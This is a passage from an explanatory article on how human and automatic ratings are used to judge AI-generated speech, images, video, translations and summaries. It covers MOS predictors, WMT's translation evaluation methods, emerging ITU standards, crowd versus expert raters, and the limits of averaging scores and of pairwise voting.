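About half of the clips for each question were faulty, so two linguists who answered at random would disagree about half the time. An alpha of 0.82 therefore means that two linguists disagreed on roughly 9% of the clips, and an alpha of 0.46 means about 27%. They agreed most on errors they could check in a dictionary and least on delivery. Untrained raters would probably agree less, because the linguists had discussed a pilot set and refined the guidelines together. The researchers also favoured clips with unanimous answers when they balanced the sets, which raised the alpha values somewhat. For comparison, *PashtoTTS-Bench* tells researchers to report naturalness scores as unreliable if alpha is below 0.5.

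### Software as a judge of the best voices

Asking ten questions about every clip is expensive, so developers increasingly rely on MOS predictors, which are programs trained on recordings and their human scores. MOSNet, from 2019, was the first deep neural network to predict the quality of converted voices. Cooper reports that its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with listeners' scores for whole systems. Newer predictors such as UTMOS need fewer human ratings because they start from large networks already trained on unlabelled speech recordings. They work well for systems like those in their training data, but less well for new kinds of systems and other languages.

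New systems are the ones developers most want to test. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterate to Differentiate*, compared predictors with human judgments of 11 strong text-to-speech systems that can imitate a voice from a short sample. Trained raters judged synthetic versions of 100 Chinese sentences from each system, with five or six ratings per version. The researchers then checked whether the software ranked the systems in the same order:

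| Software measure | Human rating | Rank correlation, one synthesis | Rank correlation, average of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker similarity | Speaker consistency | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Share of characters recognised correctly | Content accuracy | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| UTMOSv2 | Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| DNSMOS | Naturalness | 0.09 | 0.25 |

With ordinary synthesis, the two MOS predictors were almost useless for ranking these systems. They gave all 11 nearly the same score, with a standard deviation between systems of only 0.12 for UTMOSv2 and 0.07 for DNSMOS. Yang and colleagues note that DNSMOS is also at a disadvantage because its developers trained it on the output of noise suppressors. Random error in the human ratings may also have lowered the correlations, because it matters more when the systems are similar.

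To make the differences between systems larger, Shen and colleagues had each system imitate a voice, then imitate its own imitation, and so on for ten rounds (last column). Errors accumulate, and the output of weaker systems deteriorates faster. Averaging the UTMOSv2 scores over the ten rounds raised the correlation to 0.46, but with only 11 systems a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level. The procedure also favors systems that handle their own output well, which few users will feed back to them.

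Audio language models are a newer alternative. These models accept a recording together with a written instruction, so a researcher can ask them for more than one number. Bamgbose and colleagues tested four of them alongside four MOS predictors on the clips that the linguists had judged. The table compares one of each kind on five of the ten questions, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Both gave a single score for naturalness, and the language model also had the written text:

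| Type of error | UTMOSv2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speech sounds | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Stress on the wrong syllable | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Misplaced phrase breaks | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Unsuitable speed | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Sounds no human could make | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The two columns are not fully comparable. When half the clips are faulty, a program that gives continuous scores can reach a tau of only about 0.71, even if it separates good from bad perfectly. Gemini gave yes-or-no answers, so it could reach 1. The pattern within each column is still clear. UTMOSv2 reacted to changes in the signal but not to wrong words. None of the MOS predictors detected wrong speech sounds, misplaced syllable stress or phrase breaks, although the linguists agreed well on all three.

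Gemini's success with speech sounds depended on the instructions. Without the text, its tau fell from 0.41 to −0.09. Still without the text, it recovered to 0.40 when the researchers described all ten types of error but asked for one overall score. When they asked for ten separate scores, two of the four language models gave nearly every clip full marks on all ten. Natural errors are probably harder to notice than the ones the researchers inserted, so these judges may do worse in practice.

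Such mistakes can also affect training, because some developers use predictors to select recordings or to reward a system as it learns. Onda and colleagues found that UTMOS gave lower naturalness scores to Japanese speakers with stronger accents, though every recording was of a real person. A voice trained to score well on UTMOS might therefore lose an accent that its developer wanted to keep. Similarly, Yang and colleagues say that systems trained to minimise speech recognition error rates tend to produce monotonous speech.

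Cooper and colleagues ask researchers who report scores predicted by a model to label them "predicted MOS" and explain why they chose that model. The evidence supports using predictors to find badly broken output during development, but not to decide which of several excellent voices is best.

### Appearance, prompt and plausibility

A generated picture can be sharp, colourful and free of noise and still show a hand with seven fingers. *Quality Prediction of AI Generated Images and Videos* (Ghildyal, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the image generator Stable Diffusion. A prompt describing a character roaming busy streets produced four pictures that looked good in the usual sense, with impressive reflections in the puddles. But the streets were empty, the neon signs bore meaningless writing, and the character stood in the middle of the road.

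A viewer who sees only the picture can notice the meaningless signs, because they contradict common knowledge, but needs the prompt to know that the empty street should be crowded. Viewers asked for one overall score have to decide how much each fault counts, and they will decide differently, just as listeners do with noisy speech.

Prompt adherence and plausibility can also conflict. The Video Quality Experts Group gives the example prompt "Create a video of a cat dancing on ice". A video of a cat walking across a frozen pond is plausible but ignores part of the request. A video of a cat pirouetting on the ice follows the prompt, but some viewers may call it implausible. The experimenter therefore has to say whether "plausible" means possible in the real world or convincing within the requested scene.

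Suppose viewers give two such videos these scores:

| Question | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| How good does the picture look? | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| How well does it follow the prompt? | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| How believable are the objects and movements? | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The averages are the same, but an advertising agency with a precise brief could use only B, while someone who needs an attractive background might prefer A. The developer of A should work on how the model interprets prompts, and the developer of B on how it renders movement.

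The order of the questions probably matters too. Viewers who have read the prompt may look for missing objects and rate the appearance lower if they notice any. To reduce this risk, an experimenter could ask about appearance before showing the prompt, much as P.835 separates its questions. For prompts that list several things, yes-or-no questions such as "Are there other people in the street?" would also show which parts of the request the generator missed.

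As with speech, the experimenter should measure agreement for each question separately. Viewers would probably agree more often on whether a street is empty than on whether a picture matches a "melancholy" style, much as the linguists agreed more on misplaced stress than on expressiveness. Low agreement on style may arise because "melancholy" means different things to different people, and not because viewers were careless. Screening out those in the minority would not make the question clearer.

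Older software for predicting image quality is little help with these questions because its developers designed it to detect damage such as blur and compression, not errors such as an extra limb. Ghildyal and colleagues point out that many of these programs compare a picture with a perfect reference, while others rely on statistical regularities of photographs that generated pictures may not share.

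Enhanced material lies between the two cases. When software sharpens an old film or enlarges a small picture, an original exists, so experimenters can use CCR to test whether people prefer the new version. But software that invents missing detail may produce a sharp, attractive face that no longer resembles the actor. Viewers would probably rate its appearance highly, so the experimenter also needs to ask whether it still looks like the same person.

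Users of interactive tools also care about how the system behaves. SIGMM Records' *Quality of Multimedia Experience in the Age of Generative AI* lists generation speed and response time as possible influences on users' experience, along with perceptual quality and consistency of meaning. A test that shows viewers only finished clips leaves out the waiting and failed attempts that a user may have gone through to get them.

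### Work on standards

The Video Quality Experts Group has set up a project to standardise human tests and software measures for generated media. The project's page, *Subjective and objective assessment of GenAI content (SOGAI)*, says that a request such as "Rate the quality of this video" must be expanded into questions about specific aspects. For automatic dubbing, these include the accuracy of the translation and how well the lips match the words. For other tasks, they include consistency with the prompt, adherence to a style and overall plausibility. The group acknowledges that judging prompt adherence is inherently subjective and that the right questions depend on the use.

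Gutiérrez and Brunnström report that the project first met in May 2025 at Meta's headquarters in California. Researchers from Meta described lessons from large tests of video enlargement and automatic dubbing. Other speakers discussed how people use ACR scales and presented a collection of rated, AI-generated 360-degree images. Gutiérrez and Brunnström also report that both of the project's talks at the next meeting, in December 2025, were about codecs based on neural networks. These codecs compress an existing picture, so the usual methods that use a reference still apply.

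The ITU has also begun with the cases closest to its traditional work. In June 2026, Study Group 12 had a first text for P.OQAI, a planned standard for software that assesses AI-enhanced video (ITU, 2026). The group approved seven new work items at its meeting that month, according to the ITU, but none of their titles mentions generated speech, images or video. A different study group had put forward F.748.57, which sets technical requirements and assessment methods for multimedia applications that use generative AI (ITU, 2025).

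China submitted *Study on Subjective Quality Assessment Methods for AI-Generated Video* (2026) on 4 September 2026 to ITU-R's Working Party 6C, which deals with programme production and quality assessment for broadcasting. The working party met in Geneva from 28 September to 1 October. ITU lists the contribution as an information document, a category for sharing findings rather than proposing the text of a standard. Only members with an ITU account can read it.

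Until a dedicated standard exists, experimenters can take much of their procedure from existing standards, including the number of raters, the random order, the screening and the statistical analysis, but they have to write and test the questions themselves. Before paying for a full test, they could run a pilot with a few dozen clips and several raters per clip to see which questions people answer consistently.

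## Rating machine-written text and conversation

One of the seven work items that ITU-T's Study Group 12 approved in June 2026 concerns text from language models. Its provisional name is P.PTQ, and ITU-T expects to finish it in December 2027. According to ITU-T's *Subjective evaluation of text quality in passive applications* (2026), it will cover summaries, translations and texts written from notes, all of which the user requests and then reads. It excludes chatbots because their text is part of a conversation with the user.

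Raters will judge a text on its own and in relation to the input, such as the article a model summarised. They will answer questions about grammar and clarity, style, and whether the content is true. ITU-T also wants the tests to reflect how people use the text, because people reading live captions may have different expectations from people reading a translated contract.

A separate project, P.AI-MOS, deals with interactive systems. ITU-T's *Objective quality assessment method for QoE in multimodal interaction with AI applications*, registered in September 2025 and due in 2027, covers assistants that see and talk with the user in real time and agents that carry out tasks. The participants plan to agree on a test protocol, collect human ratings and then develop software that predicts them. The faults they list, such as distorted sound or a long wait for the first word, come mostly from networks,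 codecs and devices. A high score would therefore mean that the conversation ran smoothly, but the assistant could still have given bad advice.

ITU-T's *Framework for quality evaluation of conversational AI (C-AI) system*, known as E.AIQ, will instead define performance indicators for systems such as customer-service assistants, as the basis for an "artificial intelligence quotient". ITU-T registered the framework in 2020 and now gives 2026 as its target date.

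ITU-T has had a standard for older spoken dialogue systems, P.851, since 2003. People carry out tasks with a telephone service and then fill in questionnaires about it. This works well when callers know whether they succeeded, for instance in finding a train connection, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may not know whether the answer is right.

### How translation researchers developed similar methods

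Researchers in machine translation have been collecting ratings of machine-written text for decades. Many of their methods come from WMT, an annual conference where developers enter their systems in a competition. Its main method has changed several times:

| Years | What the raters did |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Rated meaning and fluency on five-point scales |
| 2008–2016 | Ranked several translations of the same sentence |
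| From 2017 | Rated one translation at a time from 0 to 100 |
| 2024–2025 | Marked errors, then gave a score from 0 to 100 |
| 2026 | Did the same with several translations side by side |

Ranking translations at first seemed more reliable than rating them. In 2007, raters' agreement was 0.37 for ranking translations and 0.31 for rating how well they conveyed the meaning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Graham, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* that agreement on rankings was only 0.26 to 0.40 from 2011 to 2014. Even when the same person ranked the same translations twice, agreement was at most 0.58. Most of the raters were researchers competing with their own systems, and they slightly favoured those systems' translations even though the names were hidden.

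Rankings also don't show how much better one translation is than another. The number of judgments needed grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, which is why WMT changed its method, according to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022). Nor do rankings easily show progress from year to year, an objection that Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) raise in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*

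Graham and colleagues proposed direct assessment. In its original form, a rater sees a human reference translation and scores from 0 to 100 how well the machine translation expresses the same meaning. Raters need to know only the target language, so they are easy to recruit online. The researchers put the cost at about $40 per system for each language direction and question.

Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, used the method on ten entries from WMT's 2022 German–English competition. It has these steps:

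1. Give each rater 100 translations, about 20 of which are controls. Some controls repeat a translation exactly, and others are copies with some words replaced at random.
2. Check whether the rater marks down the damaged copies by clearly more than their scores for exact repeats differ. Discard raters who fail a significance test at the 5% level.
3. Standardise the remaining scores for each rater.
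4. Average the standardised scores for each system.

The damaged copies resemble the gold questions in crowdsourced listening tests. Unlike P.910's correlation rule, which compares a rater's scores with the group's, this check compares them only with each other, so a rater with unusual but consistent opinions can pass.

The standardised score is

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

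If one rater averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and another averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, an 80 from the first and a 70 from the second both become a standard score of 1. Standardizing removes rater bias and differences in how widely raters spread their scores. It can also remove real differences in quality, because a rater who happens to receive better translations than another still ends up with the same mean of zero.

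In the test by Haq and colleagues, only 42 of 225 online raters passed the check when they read the translations themselves, and 48 of 242 passed when a synthetic voice read them aloud. But in an earlier WMT-style test in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019), half of the 13,214 ratings came from raters who passed.

In both versions of the test, even the raters who passed put the human translation last. Haq and colleagues suggest that these raters preferred literal translations to a human translation that departed from the reference. Listeners in MUSHRA tests of synthetic speech also seemed to mark down good readings that differed from the labelled recording.

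### Experts who mark errors

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-evaluate entries from WMT's 2020 competition. The translators worked with whole documents and marked each error with its type and severity. A major error counted 5 points, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1 and a completely garbled passage 25, so a sentence with no errors scored 0. A sentence with two awkward phrases and one wrong word that changes its meaning would score 7.

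The researchers also asked online workers and a separate group of professionals to rate the translations from 0 to 6. Here are the ranks of some of the ten entries in each language direction:

| Translation | WMT's own test | Online workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors | Error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German: Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| English–German: Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
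| English–German: OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Chinese–English: Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.62 |
| Chinese–English: VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5.03 |
| Chinese–English: DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.48 |

Human P was an existing translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last, but the professionals ranked it above every machine translation, as they did all the human translations in both language directions.

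The professionals' rankings were almost the same whether they marked errors or only gave a score. This suggests their expertise mattered more than the error marking. The online workers ranked the entries differently on the same simple scale, although they gave only one rating per passage and the professionals gave three. In WMT's Chinese–English test, raters also compared the translations with a reference instead of the Chinese original, which may have disadvantaged freer translations.

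Error marking still gives developers more information. Mistranslated words caused most of the major errors in both language directions, so developers could gain most by reducing them. The two professional methods agreed much less on individual passages, where their rank correlation was about 0.5, than on whole systems.

The error scores depend partly on the researchers' judgment, because they chose the weight of 5 for major errors after trying values from 1 to 10. Raters also differed in strictness. In English–German, the strictest rater gave an average of 2.45 error points and the most lenient gave 1.69. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking would take about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English.

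*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) simplified the method by having raters mark errors as major or minor, without classifying them by type, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. In a test with 12 English–German systems and a human translation, this was faster and cheaper than full error marking and about as reliable.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

WMT used this simpler method for most languages in 2025. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the organisers divided the work into tasks of about an hour. They dropped the planted bad translations because these were expensive and not very reliable. Instead, they gave all raters for a language one task in common, so that they could compare the raters' strictness and consistency. Two raters judged each passage.

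The correlation between raters ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai and 0.23 for English–Chinese to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. Careless raters can lower the correlation, but so can translations of similar quality. A low correlation is still a reason not to rely on one person's score for a passage.

Human translations no longer had a clear lead. They were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14. Freitag and colleagues' finding that professionals always preferred human translations therefore applies to the systems of 2020 but not to current ones.

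For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to show raters several translations at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this with professional translators who judged ten English–Japanese translations of the same 97 passages. Except for the time, the figures are points on the scale from 0 to 100:

| Translations shown together | Seconds per passage | Average difference between two raters | Average difference between one rater's two scores | Mean score of Gemini | Mean score of the weakest system |
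|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 80.4 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 85.4 | 68.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 83.2 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 82.5 | 66.0 |

Showing raters three translations of the same source together cut rating time by 31% and increased agreement between raters. Raters have to read the source only once, and noticing an error in one translation helps them find it in another.

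The table only partly supports Zouhar and colleagues' description of the scores as absolute. The weakest system gained almost 11 points when raters saw it next to one other translation. The human translation moved from fifth place when raters saw each translation alone to third when they saw three or four. A score of 70 therefore does not mean the same thing in both layouts, even though the rankings were similar.

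The new ratings also provide evidence about software that predicts translation quality. *In the Blind* (2026) used such software to help choose the best of several machine translations of each document, and WMT's human raters then scored the results. The chosen translations by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about two points of each of the six strongest entries on the same passages. Those from a smaller, openly available model scored 14 to 17 points below these entries. MetricX, one of the programs, gave its best average score to a model whose chosen translations averaged only 54 out of 100 with human raters.

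### Crowd and expert ratings of summaries

Summaries are closer to what P.PTQ will cover than to telephone speech. Sebastian Möller of TU Berlin, one of the researchers who have studied them most, is P.PTQ's editor, according to ITU. He and two colleagues had already tested the kind of questions the standard will need. *Towards a Reliable and Robust Methodology for Crowd-Based Subjective Quality Assessment* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2020) proposed asking online workers about both the language and the content of summaries, because laboratory tests are slow and expensive.

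*Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2020) then compared online workers with experts, using 50 German summaries of posts from a telephone company's customer forum. Workers had to pass a language test and show that they could recognise good and bad summaries. The researchers also discarded answers that took less than 90 seconds. For each summary, 24 workers answered nine questions on a five-point scale.

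The workers answered the first six questions without seeing the original posts, so that they judged only the text in front of them. Two students in a linguistics master's programme answered the same questions as experts. The table shows how strongly the workers' MOSs correlated with the experts' average:

| Question | Text that raters saw | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | Summary | 0.83 |
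| Clear references, such as pronouns | Summary | 0.74 |
| Overall quality | Summary | 0.73 |
| Grammar | Summary | 0.71 |
| Usefulness of the summary | Summary and customer's question | 0.69 |
| Focus | Summary | 0.66 |
| How much of the information it keeps | Summary, question and posts | 0.62 |
| Absence of repetition | Summary | 0.58 |
| Usefulness of the original posts | Summary, question and posts | 0.46 |

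Workers and experts agreed more on the structure of a summary than on how much information it kept. With 50 summaries, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

The experts themselves had often disagreed at first. They met to discuss every disagreement and wrote more detailed definitions. After that, they gave identical scores in 70 to 88% of cases, depending on the question. Their final scores are therefore not independent. The discussion may have removed mistakes, but one expert may also have persuaded the other.

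The researchers also tried three alternatives to a plain MOS for these summaries. Taking the most common answer gave lower correlations than the MOS for all nine questions, as did MACE, a program that estimates how competent each worker is. CrowdTruth, which weights workers by their agreement, was slightly better than the MOS for two questions and worse for the rest.

### What carries over from listening tests

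It is as important to randomise the order of samples and hide their source when rating text as when rating speech. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and language models compared two Cockney retellings of the same story, one by a human translator and one by GPT-4. When the researchers swapped the authorship labels, the human raters' choices shifted by 11.6 percentage points and the models' by 66.7.

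Raters can be screened here too, but planted errors have to suit the task. Someone who notices randomly replaced words may still miss a subtle mistranslation. Raters who pass a check by reading one sentence may not read a five-page report to the end.

The sample-size calculation is the same, but each rating takes longer. Raters in the 2025 competition spent 89 seconds on a typical English–Japanese passage, compared with 12 seconds for a video clip in NTT's ACR test. The 7,182 ratings for this language pair therefore took about 178 hours. When the budget is limited, Freitag and colleagues recommend rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents instead of more sentences from a few. Speech experimenters similarly gain more from adding talkers than from adding sentences by the same talker.

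Raters need enough context. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) criticises the common practice of showing single sentences in random order. A rater who sees only one sentence cannot notice that a translation calls the same person "the director" in that sentence and "the headmistress" in the next. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) adds that expert raters are important for evaluating strong systems, because the studies that supported crowdsourcing had used older, weaker systems.

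Incomplete reporting is also a problem in research on text. Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021) found in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization* that few papers describe the raters, the task and the procedure.

Full reporting at least lets readers judge a weak test. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of chatbot flattery, used five human raters to check its AI judges. It reports that one rater was the author and three were the author's family members. The raters also treated as one two qualities that the study was meant to distinguish, while the AI judges kept them apart. More raters would not have solved this problem, but a pilot might have shown that the questions were unclear.

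Conversations need a different design because no two are alike. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), online workers chatted with a system and then rated the conversation on seven continuous scales. This is closer to an old telephone conversation test than to a listening test. A rater who asks difficult questions may get worse answers, so a low score can reflect the rater, the questions or the system. If every rater talks to every system and receives the same tasks, the effects of the rater and the questions partly cancel out.

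### When an opinion is not enough

A MOS can show that a recording sounds good to listeners, but it can't show that a chatbot's answer is true. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that two medicines are safe to take together. Of 100 raters, 90 don't know better and give the answer a 5, and ten pharmacists give it a 1. The MOS is 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.24. With 1,000 raters in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about ±0.07, but the dangerous answer would still score 4.6.

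Screening raters by how well they agree with the group could make matters worse. If a test contains many such answers, the pharmacists' scores will correlate poorly with the MOSs, and the screening may exclude the pharmacists.

Raters can check a translation or a summary against the original if they have the time and the skill. P.PTQ could therefore include questions about truthfulness, although workers and experts in the summarisation study agreed less on content than on structure. A chatbot's answer often has no original to check against, so someone has to look up the facts. The result is then better expressed as the share of correct answers than as a MOS.

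Ordinary readers can also miss flaws in long or technical answers, even when nothing in them is plainly false. They can say whether a legal explanation is clear, but only a lawyer can say whether it leaves out an important exception. The experimenter can ask ordinary readers to rate clarity and experts to rate content, then report the two scores separately, because an average would hide the fact that a clear answer is badly incomplete.

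In other cases, no expert can settle the matter. If someone asks whether to move back home to care for a parent, raters may disagree because they value duty and independence differently. A MOS would hide this split, so the experimenter should publish the distribution and check whether it differs between groups, such as older and younger raters. The consistency-weighted MOS would treat some raters' values as errors, because it gives less weight to people who disagree with the majority.

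### The argument against averaging

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue that mean ratings can misrepresent people's preferences even in a well-run test. They treat a text generator as a lottery, because users don't know in advance which text they will get. A rating then estimates a text's value to the reader, and a mean rating estimates the lottery's average value. Comparing these averages shows which system a reader prefers only if the reader's preferences meet certain conditions.

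One of their objections concerns rounding. Suppose a reader values texts on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 but has to give a whole number, and always rounds up:

| System | Value of its texts | Ratings | Mean value | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Half 3.1, half 4.1 | Half 4, half 5 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Y | All 3.9 | All 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The reader gets more from Y, but X has the higher mean rating. This reversal can happen only when the systems are close in value, as they often are when developers make small improvements. It is also less likely with real raters than with this very regular one, because people near a boundary sometimes choose the lower number and sometimes the higher, and averaging over many of them recovers much of the information lost to rounding.

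Another objection is that a mean barely reflects rare but serious failures. A company may be unable to use a chatbot that insults one customer in a thousand, however good its other answers are, yet those insults would lower its mean score on the five-point scale by at most 0.004. This objection is harder to answer, and the practical solution is to count unacceptable answers separately.

Raters may also use different ranges of the scale. If one person spreads scores over 80 points and another over ten, the first has eight times as much influence on the average difference between two systems. Standardising each rater's scores reduces this imbalance, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that it does not guarantee comparable scores. They recommend continuous scales and, where possible, showing raters examples of the best and worst output. This is feasible for translation but not for story writing,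 because there is no single best story.

For open-ended texts, they propose that raters read several texts from each system and then estimate the chance that one system is the better writer. They tested this with 90 online workers, who each read stories for five prompts by a human author and by four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, from the smallest, Ada, to the largest, Davinci. An asterisk marks a significant result at the 10% level:

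| Comparison | Expected result | Estimated chance that the first writes better | Difference in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage better | 69%* | 0.64* |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie better | 63%* | 0.32 |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci better | 58%* | 0.24 |
| Ada and human | Human better | 42%* | −0.82* |
| Human and Davinci | No difference | 54% | −0.39* |

The new method gave all five expected results and five-point ratings gave only two, but the gap would be smaller at the usual 5% significance level. The new method would then give four, losing its result for Ada and the human author, and the ratings would give three, because they would no longer show a difference between the human author and Davinci.

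The last expected result is also doubtful. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky base it on earlier research in which people could not tell human stories from Davinci's. But readers who cannot tell which of two stories a person wrote may still enjoy one more than the other.

They argue that the ratings did not fail for lack of raters, since they calculated that both methods had nearly 100% power to detect differences of the observed size. But a test with that much power would have found those differences significant, so the calculation can't rule out chance. The two differences that the ratings missed were both in the expected direction.

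They acknowledge that their method shows how likely people are to prefer a system but not by how much, and that some raters don't understand probabilities. The method's main advantage is that raters decide for themselves how much an occasional terrible story should count, but nobody else can see how they decided.

### Ratings or votes between two answers

Chatbot developers often rely on votes instead of ratings. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind, users choose the better of two models' answers. A statistical model then turns the votes into a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model, a common choice, gives every system a strength s:

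P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A wins 75% of its comparisons with B, its strength is three times B's. If C wins 60% of its comparisons with B, its strength is 1.5 times B's. The model then predicts that A will beat C in 3 / (3 + 1.5) = 67% of cases, even if nobody has compared them. This saves many comparisons, but it assumes that one number describes each system. If A is better at programming and C at poetry, the result will depend on what users ask.

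Voters don't need to agree on what "good" means, and they can choose between two excellent answers that would both receive a 5. But a vote does not show whether either answer was acceptable. It also ignores the size of the difference, as in this example with ten questions:

| | Seven questions | Three questions | Mean rating | Votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 7 |
| Chatbot Y | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 3 |

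In a pairwise comparison, system X can win 70% of the votes even though three of its ten answers are terrible. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also criticize pairwise comparison for this, so their objections to averaging do not support replacing it with voting.

Showing answers together can also introduce biases. Graham and colleagues rated translations one at a time partly because they expected a good translation to lower the score of the one next to it. Zouhar and colleagues found this effect in 2026, but it was very small. A translation's position on the screen and its similarity to its neighbours also made little difference. But the raters were professional translators who had to mark individual errors. Volunteers who read two long answers quickly may be more easily influenced by order, length or a confident tone.

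Randomising which answer appears on the left prevents a bias towards that side from favouring one system. It does not correct for a preference for long answers. Experimenters can detect that preference by comparing answers of similar length or including length in the statistical model.

Small voting tests need the same care as small rating tests. *Rent-a-RAG* (2026), a study of hidden marks in text, used random order and hid each text's source. But it had only five raters, and 36 of its 108 pairs received just one rating. The human ratings correlated with those of an AI judge at 0.24 for whether two sentences contained the same information and at 0.46 for differences in answer quality. The researchers consider this enough to support using the AI judge on a large scale. Both correlations are significant but too low to show that the judge could replace human raters for individual answers.
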